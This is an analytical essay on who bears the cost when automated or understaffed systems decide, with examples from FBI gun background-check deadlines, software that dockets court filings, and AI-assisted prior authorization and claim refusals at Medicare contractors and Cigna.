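When the FBI has too few examiners, the default determines who bears the consequences. Suppose a staff shortage leaves another 10,000 checks unfinished at the deadline, and 4.6 per cent of the buyers are barred. Under the federal rule, about 460 barred people can get a gun if their dealers are willing, which puts others at risk. Under the stricter rule, the 460 cannot buy one, but about 9,540 lawful buyers must also wait until someone finishes their checks.

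Gun owners have a reason to want a deadline even if they trust today's examiners. If there were none, a government hostile to gun ownership could obstruct sales by leaving examiner posts vacant, without having to pass a law or defend a refusal in court. Under the federal rule, a government that wanted more sales could also cut the number of examiners, so that more sales went ahead before their checks were finished. Lawful buyers stuck in a queue would complain, but a sale to a barred buyer may go unnoticed because the FBI eventually purges the unfinished check.

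The 2020–21 figures suggest that a longer deadline, though an obvious compromise, would leave most late checks unresolved. The FBI finished only about a quarter of the late checks before purging them. If it had worked the same way with a deadline of ten business days instead of three, it would have resolved at most that quarter in time, and the other three-quarters would have reached the new deadline unanswered. But the FBI might well work differently under a longer deadline, since it currently aims to finish every check by the third day and has less reason to hurry afterwards.

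### Ten days for buyers under 21

Congress allowed a longer deadline for buyers under 21 in the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022. For these buyers, NICS must also contact the state's criminal history or juvenile justice office, its keeper of mental health records, and the local police. It does this mostly by automatic email. The FBI has three business days to decide whether there is cause to investigate a possible juvenile record. If there is, the dealer must wait until ten business days after first contacting NICS, unless the answer comes sooner.

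The Department of Justice treats an agency's failure to reply within three days as cause to investigate, which can add up to seven business days to the buyer's wait. Michigan's software also attached a consequence to a missing reply, but the consequence was a fraud finding against the person who hadn't answered. Cause to investigate is a much weaker conclusion to draw from a missing reply than fraud, although the buyer still has to wait because a government office failed to answer.

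Some of that waiting can't produce any information. FBI experts estimate that more than half of the states and territories have laws against sharing juvenile justice records, juvenile mental health records or both. An agency that replies that it can't legally share them doesn't extend the wait, but if it ignores the email, the wait can run to ten days. Two 19-year-olds with identical histories could therefore wait for different periods depending on whether a clerk replied.

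The proposed rule asked for comments on a remedy in which a state would certify once that its law forbids sharing. The FBI would then stop treating a covered agency's failure to reply as a reason for further delay. The missing label in Pennsylvania's sealing software was a similar problem, since one correction could have settled a whole class of cases without a person looking at each.

The Department of Justice also proposed a new answer for dealers, "No Known Prohibitors", for cases in which nothing found so far counts against the buyer but some agency hasn't replied or isn't allowed to share its records. It reasoned that both "proceed" and "open" would be inaccurate, since "proceed" implies that every agency has replied and the FBI has stopped looking, so the case isn't "open". This resembles what Afane and colleagues recommend for incomplete unemployment claims, except that the answer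 doesn't specify which record is missing and the sale may still go ahead.

The rule that the longer deadline applies only to possible juvenile records is harder to defend. If the search turns up a possible adult felony conviction for a 20-year-old but no possible juvenile record, the dealer may sell after three business days, whereas a possible juvenile record with the same missing information can delay the sale for ten.

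NRA-ILA's *Biden’s FBI Boasts About its Young Adult Waiting Period* (2024), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argues that the law imposes a waiting period on young adults and that their checks are never instant. The department says no three- or ten-day wait is mandatory, since a sale can proceed as soon as every agency has cleared the buyer. Both are partly right. NICS generally places these sales in delayed status at the start, so very few young buyers can leave with a gun immediately, but how long they wait depends on how quickly the agencies reply.

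The extra inquiries do find disqualifying records. The Boerne Star, a Texas newspaper, reports that the 500th denial specific to the new law came in December 2023, after a state police officer supplied records of drug use that NICS didn't have. The FBI says in its budget request that it has denied 4,782 transactions since the under-21 checks began in October 2022. That total may include buyers whom the ordinary search would have caught anyway, so it doesn't measure how many denials the longer wait made possible.

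### Better records and more automation

Both sides want courts and police to report more complete records. NSSF's *FixNICS Campaign* (2025) argues that a check is only as good as the records in the database. If a clerk entered the outcome of the 1999 case, NICS could settle the man's check in seconds under either default. The entry would also help a state decide whether to seal his record.

Progress is hard to judge from the official reports. Under the Fix NICS Act, federal agencies must certify twice a year how well they report records and set four-year plans for improvement. The Department of Justice received certifications from all 46 agencies that owed one for each period from January 2022 to June 2023. That shows the agencies filed their paperwork, but much of the missing information is in county courthouses, which federal agencies don't run.

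People whom NICS has wrongly denied or repeatedly delayed can also apply to the FBI's Voluntary Appeal File, so that an examiner researches their history once instead of at every purchase. The FBI received 14,891 applications in the 2025 fiscal year, 51 per cent more than the year before. Like a petition to seal a record, the file helps only people who know about it and are willing to do the paperwork.

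The FBI's 2026 funding request includes $4.9 million for a software team that would increase the number of final decisions made "without human intervention". The agency also reports a backlog of nearly 500 maintenance and improvement requests for NICS. It expects more checks, and taking over the decisions on certain state gun permits could add up to 1.68 million a year. Automating the delayed checks that are easy to resolve would give examiners more time for the hard ones, provided the software doesn't decide cases where a disposition is missing.

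More automation would also make it more important to audit approvals, and the law limits how the FBI can do that. According to a rule in the Federal Register (2004), the FBI audits approvals and refers any mistaken sale it finds to ATF. It used to carry out some of these audits as late as 75 days after the decision. Congress then required it to destroy identifying information about approved buyers within 24 hours, so the audit now has to happen within a day. That is enough time for an auditor to catch a misread record, but she can't check a month later whether a court has since reported a conviction. Gun owners value the 24-hour limit because it prevents the FBI from building a register of who owns guns, but it also leaves some mistaken approvals undetected.

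A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2025 and 2026, H.R. 613, would require a report on unresolved NICS checks from 2010 to 2021. A full count would be useful, but it couldn't show how many of the buyers were barred, because the FBI has purged the unfinished checks from those years. Giffords wants a regulation requiring the FBI to keep incomplete records until it reaches a decision. Gun-rights groups would probably resist this as another step towards a register.

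The FBI could answer the question with a smaller project that leaves the default and the purge unchanged. Each year it could draw a random sample of 1,000 late checks and research them fully in the weeks before it purges them. If 46 of the buyers turned out to be barred, the share among all late checks would be about 4.6 per cent, give or take 1.3 points. At five hours a check, the work would occupy about three examiners for a year. Some court files will be missing, and those cases would have to be counted as unknown. With 100 unknowns, the true share could be anywhere from 4.6 to 14.6 per cent before allowing for sampling error, still a far narrower range than the present one.

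## Court filings: which documents software may accept without a clerk

The examiner has to meet the deadline in a gun check, but in a lawsuit it is usually the person filing a document, who can lose the case by being a day late.

Suppose a company buys a woman's old credit card debt and sues her for $3,000. She has until the end of Friday to file an answer, the document in which a defendant responds to the claim. She submits it through the court's website at 9.15 that evening, when the clerk's office is closed.

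### What a clerk checks

Under the Superior Court of Fulton County's *Standing Order Regarding Electronic Filing for Civil Cases* (2025), which applies in Atlanta, the clerk then checks whether the filer has paid any fee due, whether the file opens and is free of viruses, and whether the document meets the court's requirements. If it passes, the clerk accepts it and enters it on the docket, the official list of documents and events in a case. Otherwise, the clerk rejects it and tells the filer why.

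The court dates the woman's answer from Friday evening even if the clerk accepts it on Tuesday, so a slow clerk doesn't make her late. The creditor's time to respond to a document served through the system starts when the clerk accepts it. Delay does most harm to people whose filings have defects. If the clerk finds a defect in her answer on Tuesday, her deadline has passed, and she must petition the court to keep the original date. A rejection at 9.20 on Friday evening would have left her more than two hours to fix the file.

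One docket entry can also set off several others. Collier Clerk, a county court office in Florida, gives the example of a lawyer's notice that she is joining a case. A clerk would normally have to docket the notice, add the lawyer to the case, enter a not-guilty plea, possibly change a court date and send her the charging document. Collier's system does all of this from one entry. It also stores the dates on which a defendant received the claim and filed an answer, to determine later whether a default should issue. If the woman's answer never reaches her docket, a system like this will treat her as not having responded.

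### From an uploaded file to a docket entry

Courts have turned to software partly because they can't hire enough clerks. Thomson Reuters' *Staffing Operations and Technology 2025 survey of State Courts* (2025) found widespread shortages, particularly of clerks. Much of the software comes from CSI, a Florida company that Tyler Technologies later bought. An early version, described in Court Technology Bulletin's *Clerk Bot* (2017), recorded how staff moved through their programs and entered data, then replayed those steps with data from each new document.

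Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a presentation to Texas court officials, describes a system that divides the work among five programs, which it calls robots. The first watches the queue and locks each new filing for automated review. The second downloads the document and classifies it, for instance as an answer or a motion. The third compares the details the filer typed into the online form with those in the document and determines what to do with the filing. The fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing, and the fifth enters it in the clerk's own case system.

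To process the woman's answer, the software would read the title, extract the case number and parties, and check that she is the defendant in that case. If everything matches and the answer meets the court's rules, the software can docket it. If a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7, it can send the filing to a clerk. The threshold calculation applies fairly directly here because the doubt is about how to read the digit.

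### Mistakes that stay hidden

Tyler says clerks in Texas take an average of 2.15 minutes to review an envelope, a bundle of documents submitted together. At the $50,000 salary Tyler uses in its savings estimates, each review costs about 86 cents. Almost any error costs more, so every threshold for accepting documents without a clerk will be high, but some should be much higher than others.

If the software labels the woman's answer as an amended answer, anyone who opens the docket can see the mistake and a clerk can correct it. At an average cost of $10, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

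If the software puts the answer in a stranger's case, nobody may notice. The woman has a receipt showing that she submitted something. The creditor has no reason to look for an answer, because most people it sues never send one. The creditor asks for judgment, and she may learn what happened only when her employer starts withholding part of her wages. A court can set the judgment aside, but by then she has lost money and needs to prove what went wrong. Suppose one misplaced filing in ten goes unnoticed and each unnoticed one costs $5,000. The expected cost of a misplaced filing is then at least $500, and the threshold is above 99.8 per cent.

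The dollar amounts are invented, but they show why a court shouldn't use one confidence threshold for the whole document. The software could docket the answer when it is 95 per cent sure of the document type, provided it is nearly certain which case the answer belongs to. Checking the names as well as the case number would often provide that certainty, because a misread digit will seldom lead to another case with the same defendant. If the same company has sued the same woman twice, a clerk should check which case the answer belongs to.

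Sorting filings by difficulty can miss how harmful a mistake would be. Difficulty affects how often the software makes mistakes, but the harm from each one depends on whether anyone catches it in time. In *On the Docket*, Sal (2025), who directs AI automation at Tyler, groups filings by volume and complexity and lists change of address notices among the simple ones. These notices are easy to read, but entering one in the wrong case could send someone's hearing notices to a stranger's home.

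A court can reduce that harm by telling people what it has done. If the court emailed the woman the name of the case in which it docketed her answer, she would have a chance to object. Fulton County emails filers when it accepts or rejects a document, unless they use the courthouse's public terminals. Those terminals serve people without a computer, who are probably less likely to have a lawyer watching the docket for them.

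Accepting and rejecting a filing should have different thresholds, as should granting and refusing a licence. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies a policy with two cut-offs, under which software accepts cases above the upper one, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the rest to people. A court could drop the lower cut-off and have a clerk confirm every rejection. In Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, the robot returned 448 of the 31,113 filings it handled in two groups of courts over a year. A clerk who spent 2.15 minutes on each returned filing would need about 16 hours a year to check them all. The software could still warn the woman on Friday evening that her file seems defective, and a clerk could decide on Monday whether to reject it.

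### Texas and the Monday backlog

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that supports American courts, gives one of the few public accuracy figures in *Improving document processing with automation*. It reports that the model got about 60 per cent right when a Texas court first used it, on a single type of case. Staff then reviewed its decisions, and each clerk's office supplied data for its own model. Accuracy rose to almost 95 per cent, which NCSC describes as "better than human performance".

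NCSC doesn't define accuracy or give the clerks' rate. If 95 per cent means the share of filings handled correctly, one filing in twenty is handled incorrectly, and the figure doesn't separate bad labels from filings put in the wrong case. The account comes from a longer one in NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts 2025* (2025), which draws on an interview with the Texas courts' director of information services. The longer version also claims better-than-human accuracy, but doesn't include the 95 per cent figure. It doesn't explain how the court made sure the software was performing well, beyond describing the staff time saved.

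A comparison with clerks is also unreliable if the clerks' own entries are treated as the correct answers. If clerks got 5 per cent of entries wrong, software that made no mistakes would score 95 per cent, and software that had learned to copy the clerks' mistakes would score higher. A reliable comparison therefore needs someone else to check both the clerks' entries and the software's.

The software also ran at weekends, so staff who handled the next steps arrived on Monday to two and a half days' worth of approved filings. They told the court that they always felt behind. The court now runs the software only during business hours. NCSC doesn't name the county, but the Texas Judicial Council's *Data Committee Report and Recommendations* (2024) describes a similar case in Tarrant County, where the software stopped running at night and at weekends so that staff could catch up.

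When clerks accepted these filings by hand, the delay spread out the work for everyone who handled them afterward. The software didn't create any of the filings, but it removed that delay, so they piled up at the next desk. An office that measured only the time to acceptance would have recorded an improvement.

If the court switches the software off at weekends, filings pile up before they are checked instead of after, and filers can't learn of defects until Monday. The court could instead let the software check filings at any hour, warn filers of problems immediately, and release accepted documents to staff in steady batches. Staff would then avoid the Monday rush, and the woman wouldn't have to wait to hear that her file won't open.

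The Council's committee recommended seeking money to extend the software across the state. Texas handles more than 9.4 million envelopes a year, and Tyler estimates that reviewing them requires more than 161 full-time staff. At $50,000 each, their salaries total about $8 million. That is the most the state could save in salaries at this step, before paying for the software and the extra work of checking it.

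### Automation rates in Palm Beach and Fulton

Palm Beach County in Florida automates more than 50,000 documents a month, and people review about half of them, according to Sal. Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control* reports that Fulton County's system completes 93 per cent of its work without staff, which the company calls "lights-out processing". Both figures come from the vendor, and neither measures accuracy.

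The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Annual Budget* for the 2025 fiscal year confirms part of the claim. It states that the office processed about 40 per cent of court filings with AI, and that its system can docket electronic filings without a clerk. It doesn't give an error rate for those entries. An internal audit by the office found error rates of about 0.2 per cent, but it examined the case counts that the office reports to a state body. The budget also describes work with court administrators to standardise docket codes so that automation would succeed more often. A court can therefore raise its automation rate by simplifying its docket codes, even if the software doesn't improve.

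Fulton County's standing order requires the clerk to review each submission but doesn't specify whether software may do the review. Software that only applies the clerk's fixed rules might well count as the clerk's review, but the court could settle the question in one sentence. The order contains no figures on automation or accuracy.

Fulton's 93 per cent is also unclear, because it could be a share of all filings or only of the document types that the county chose to automate. It is probably the latter. Tyler reports that the time to acceptance fell by only 8 to 12 per cent and administrative work by 5 to 10 per cent, and both should have fallen much further if 93 per cent of all filings had skipped the clerk.

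Dallas County's percentages may also cover only some filings. Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale* reports that AI fully processes 90 per cent of the district courts' family and civil filings and 70 per cent of the county courts' probate and civil filings. But the county expects to double the volume by adding the remaining docket codes, which would be hard if AI already processed most filings. Tyler gives total filings for Tarrant County, where the robot handled 20 per cent of filings in three county courts and 16 per cent in the probate courts.

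A lower rate could mean a more cautious court, harder documents or a wider count, so these figures don't show which county uses the software best. Sal also mentions a county that reached 85 per cent accuracy on simple, low-volume filings, and counts this as an early success. That may have been good enough to start with if clerks were checking the results, but without those checks about one filing in seven would have been wrong.

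An error rate for each kind of mistake, measured in a random audit of accepted filings, would be more useful to other courts than any of these percentages.

### Default judgments that passed human review

If the court never docketed the woman's answer, the creditor could ask for a default judgment, in which a court rules for the creditor because the defendant did not respond. Defendants respond in fewer than 9 per cent of California's debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's papers. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive as many as 30,000 default judgment requests a year and have a few minutes for each.

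*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues) tested how well such review works. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, took a random sample of 100 cases in which a California court had granted default judgment to a company that buys debts. Three law students checked each case file against a list of legal requirements, and the majority decided.

In 37 of the 100 cases, the researchers found errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. Four cases had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and four had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. With a sample this small, four in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 10 per cent. But in a second sample of 100 requests, six had defects of the most serious kind, and the court had rejected none of the 100 on the grounds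 the researchers checked.

A court that measured software against its own past decisions would therefore have counted some correct warnings as mistakes. Worledge and colleagues avoided this by measuring the software against the students' majority verdicts. Those verdicts aren't perfect either, since the students agreed only 85 per cent of the time on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued within the time limit.

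The researchers then built a tool, the Default Assistant, to help reviewers find such defects. It converts a case file, which averages about 55 pages, into searchable text and retrieves the pages most relevant to each requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables that bear on the question. A program then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after this check, with an explanation that links to the highlighted passages. If the evidence is inadequate, the tool flags the requirement for a person to check, and the court makes the decision.

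To test the tool, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, some with it and some without. They had ten minutes per case. The website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so running out of time counted as approval.

With the tool, average accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and the time per requirement fell by about 26 per cent. The table shows the share of correct decisions on each requirement.

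| What the reviewer had to check | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 86% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 90% | 93% |
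| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 99% | 98% |

The tool alone did better than the unaided students on every requirement. Students working with the tool were at most two points more accurate than the tool alone, and they were three points less accurate on whether the request matched the complaint. The law gives a stronger reason to keep a person involved than these gains do, because only the court has the authority to give judgment.

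Students with the tool rejected 86 per cent of the cases that should never have led to judgment, while students without it rejected 79 per cent. They accepted 91 per cent of the cases without such a defect, compared with 81 per cent for students without the tool. If four cases in 100 are seriously defective, reviewers would catch about three of them with or without the tool, but they would wrongly reject about 18 sound cases without it and about nine with it. At that rate, the clearest benefit is to creditors with valid claims.

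Court staff have been rejecting very few requests, so the tool might help them differently, mainly by revealing defects they now miss. They also have as little as four minutes per case and no explicit checklist like the one the students used. That checklist may have improved the unaided students' results.

### Giving more time to doubtful cases

The students reviewed every case in full, but a court could use the tool's flags to decide where its staff spend their time. Reviewing 30,000 requests at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours. In the same time, staff could spend seven minutes on each of 12,000 flagged requests and two on each of the rest. The tool could plausibly flag two-fifths of requests, since at least 37 of the 100 audited cases had some defect. The court would probably want to prioritize possible time-limit violations over errors that a creditor could fix with an amended form.

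The court would then give less attention to defects that the tool overlooks. In the trial, reviewers with the tool caught only five of the nine breaks in the chain of ownership, the same number as reviewers without it. The court should therefore also fully review a random sample of unflagged requests.

It should also measure its reviewers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends recording four outcomes separately: a reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct output unnecessarily, or passes on a case that remains unclear. Ordinary review logs would show how often staff changed the software's output, but learning whether staff were right requires a second check. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court before any permanent use, partly because reviewers may come to trust the tool too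 much or too little after months of using it.

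## Health insurance requests: software may approve, a clinician must refuse

A court can choose to let software accept documents while a clerk confirms every rejection. Some rules in American health insurance require a similar split, in which software may approve a request for treatment but only a qualified person may refuse one.

The rule matters most in prior authorization, where an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. The insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and whether the plan covers it. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) notes that traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, has rarely required this step.

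Suppose a woman in California has chronic back pain, and her doctor asks her insurer to cover a spinal injection. The insurer's policy covers it only after six weeks of physiotherapy. If the request includes her physiotherapist's notes, software can compare them with the policy and approve the injection within seconds. If the notes are missing, the software can't refuse the request, and someone with clinical training has to look at it.

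Wrongly approving the injection costs the insurer some money, while wrongly refusing it leaves the woman in pain or paying the bill herself. The insurer also saves money on wrong refusals, so it has less reason to look for them. When promoting California's version of the rule, Senator Becker's office argued that an algorithm doesn't fully account for a patient's history and needs.

### What California's law says

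California enacted SB 1120 in September 2024. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's circumstances and, where applicable, medical history.

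Read together, the law's clauses restrict only decisions that go against the patient, though the law doesn't explicitly allow software to approve requests. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which on its own would include approvals, but it refers back to a clause about denials and modifications. Another clause lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests.

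The word "delay" is harder to interpret. When software passes the woman's request to a clinician, she waits longer than she would for an automatic approval. If that counted as delaying her care, the software could neither refuse the request nor escalate it. The legislature almost certainly did not mean this, since the same section gives insurers time to decide. It more likely meant that software may not postpone the treatment itself on medical grounds, for instance by telling her to try another month of physiotherapy.

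The insurer has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the woman's health is in serious and imminent danger. If it can't decide because a document is missing, it must tell her and her doctor in writing what it still needs and when it expects to decide. Afane and colleagues recommend much the same for incomplete unemployment claims.

But the five days start only when the insurer receives the information it reasonably needs and has requested. If the physiotherapy clinic has closed and nobody can find the notes, the request could stay open indefinitely without the insurer clearly missing a deadline. California's law, unlike the federal rule for gun sales, sets no default outcome for an incomplete request, so in practice the woman goes without the injection.

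### Medicare's test in six states

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, brought prior authorization to traditional Medicare in six states. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) describes a six-year test, WISeR, aimed at fraud, waste and abuse. In its call for applicants, CMS cites an estimate that 25 per cent of all health spending is wasted.

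In a Medicare test, six companies use AI to compare requests with existing coverage rules. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) counts 13 services under review, including epidural injections and skin substitutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CMMI Model to Test Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2025), licensed clinicians must decide on every recommendation not to pay, and the test excludes emergency care. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* explains that doctors can also treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

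The companies have a financial interest in refusals. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, reports that each company earns a share of the money its reviews save, adjusted for its performance. A Q&A about the programme on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, lists some safeguards. The companies must process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense. CMS pays them only once per patient, takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds, and may drop a company that is often inaccurate.

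These safeguards work only if patients and doctors persist. If a company wrongly refuses 100 patients, and five appeal and win while the rest give up, the company returns its share for those five but keeps it for the other 95.

The first months went badly for many people. CBS News describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for an epidural. On his first trip he learned that he needed approval, so he had to make another to get the injection. His clinic then wanted him to come back to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. Doctors in Washington state said that appeals could take weeks (Fu, 2026, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*).

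*AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, cites an estimate by federal and company officials that 62 per cent of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. Some of the other 38 per cent presumably lacked a document or didn't meet Medicare's rules, so they weren't necessarily all wrongful refusals. The newsletter also quotes an Ohio urology executive's estimate that requests took two weeks, against a target of 72 hours.

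TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems such as slow responses and technical failures. CMS says it wants to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

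The test has reduced the number of treatments. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). By June 2026, epidural injections had fallen by 15.0 per cent relative to the other states, and the other reviewed services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed, because the study covers the months of the technical failures.

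### Human oversight in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it doesn't distinguish approvals from refusals. It permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, with stricter conditions for health data. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. In California, a clinician must be involved before an insurer refuses a request, so patients don't have to ask for one.

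Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. The high-risk list includes systems that public bodies use to decide who gets healthcare benefits, and systems that price private health insurance. It doesn't clearly include a private insurer's decision on a single claim, so the woman's request might fall outside these duties even if she lived in Europe.

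### When an approval is the costly mistake

A rule that guards only against wrongful refusals suits cheap and harmless treatments better than expensive ones. KFF, a health research organisation, found that skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024, according to Financial Express. The average price per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200.

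If a clinician's review costs $100 and a wrong approval wastes the full $21,200, the software should approve a skin substitute without review only when the approval is at least 99.5 per cent likely to be correct. That estimate also has to account for false paperwork, because a dishonest supplier can learn which documents the software accepts and produce them for every patient. Neither California's law nor WISeR's clinician rule requires a person to review approvals, so an insurer needs to check a random sample of them.

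CMS may also exempt doctors whose requests nearly always succeed, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. This would spare honest doctors a lot of paperwork. But someone should still check a few of their claims, because doctors' habits can change once their requests are no longer reviewed.

### Refusals in batches at Cigna

The best-known dispute over whether a signature counts as a review concerns PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna. It checks bills after treatment, so a refusal doesn't stop the care but leaves someone to pay for it. Software compares each procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays if the patient's diagnosis is on the list; otherwise, one of its doctors signs a refusal.

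ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse 50. According to internal records, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, or about 3,000 every working day.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 78 doctors for the two months. If doctors cost $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50. But five minutes may be too little for a proper review, and former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars.

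The cost of review used to protect patients, because Cigna paid many small claims without looking at them when refusing them would have cost more. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. That saving wouldn't have justified the cost of a conventional review. A law that requires a real review before every refusal would therefore lead insurers to pay more small claims, including some for tests that don't help the patient.

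One of the refused claims was for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records didn't show an earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. The doctor treated a missing record as evidence against the patient, much as Michigan's software had treated unanswered questionnaires. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

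Cigna replies that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks and doesn't use AI. Doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients for refused claims, and they can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna's press release (2023) presents the process as a way to pay doctors faster. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal.

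Cigna has a fair point that some of these decisions require little judgment. Its policy lists more than 200 diagnoses that justify a vitamin D test, and a reviewing doctor who sees a code outside the list may have nothing to add. But if an updated code is enough to get a claim paid, some refusals probably result from coding mistakes at the doctor's office. The software could ask the office to check the code before anyone refuses the claim, and that step would not need a clinician.

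Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company argued that its medical directors made the decisions, as its health plans promised. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected that argument. It held that the plans' plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button". It also found that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. This part of the ruling rested on a clinician requirement that California had before SB 1120.

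At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' main allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors spent. The judge dismissed the complaints about PxDx from three of the six plaintiffs, because the evidence showed that their claims had never gone through it. One of the three had a claim refused because a procedure code was "missing or invalid". California's clinician rule covers only refusals based on medical necessity, so software can apparently still refuse a claim over a coding problem without a clinician, although the patient may face the same bill.

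In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent 3 million people. The two sides had proposed that written arguments on that request run until March 2027.

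### Whether a clinician would notice a mistake

According to the patients, Cigna's doctors never opened a file. Even a clinician who opens one may miss the software's mistakes. TechTarget reports that WISeR's critics expect overworked clinicians, who make the final decision, to defer to the AI. That seems plausible because staff in Michigan helped make many of the wrong fraud findings. The trial of default judgments is more encouraging, but it was too short to test whether reviewers stay attentive under a heavy workload.

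The figures from WISeR's first months cover approvals, waits and treatments, but not how often clinicians overruled the software. Even that rate would be hard to interpret. In the table, clinicians at each of three insurers overturn 20 of every 1,000 refusals that the software proposes.

| Proposed refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals that clinicians catch | Refusals overturned, per 1,000 | Wrong refusals that reach patients, per 1,000 |
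|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | One in five | 20 | 80 |
| 40% | One in twenty | 20 | 380 |

The first and third insurers have the same overturn rate, but the first has excellent software and careful clinicians, while the third has poor software and clinicians who approve almost anything. Under the formula for fallible reviewers, the third insurer's reviews prevent so few errors that they may not be worth their cost.

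Appeals don't show how many refusals were wrong either, because few people appeal. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Mondaq mentions a lawsuit against another insurer in which the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned. If patients had appealed 5 per cent of that insurer's refusals and won 90 per cent of those appeals, 4.5 per cent of its refusals would have been overturned. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so a high success rate doesn't show that the other refusals were wrong as often.

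### What the law would have to require

SB 1120 limits how long an insurer may take to decide, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the clinician's review. A fixed minimum would be crude, because some requests are simple and a reviewer could just leave a file open until the time is up. It would be more useful to limit how many refusals one clinician may sign in a day, to a number far below 3,000, and to have the regulator investigate anyone near the limit.

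The clinician also needs the patient's file. California's law already requires her to consider the patient's individual circumstances, which she can't do from two codes. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with that state's law. A legislature could make such a duty enforceable by requiring insurers to log which records the clinician opened and to give a reason for refusal that refers to the patient.

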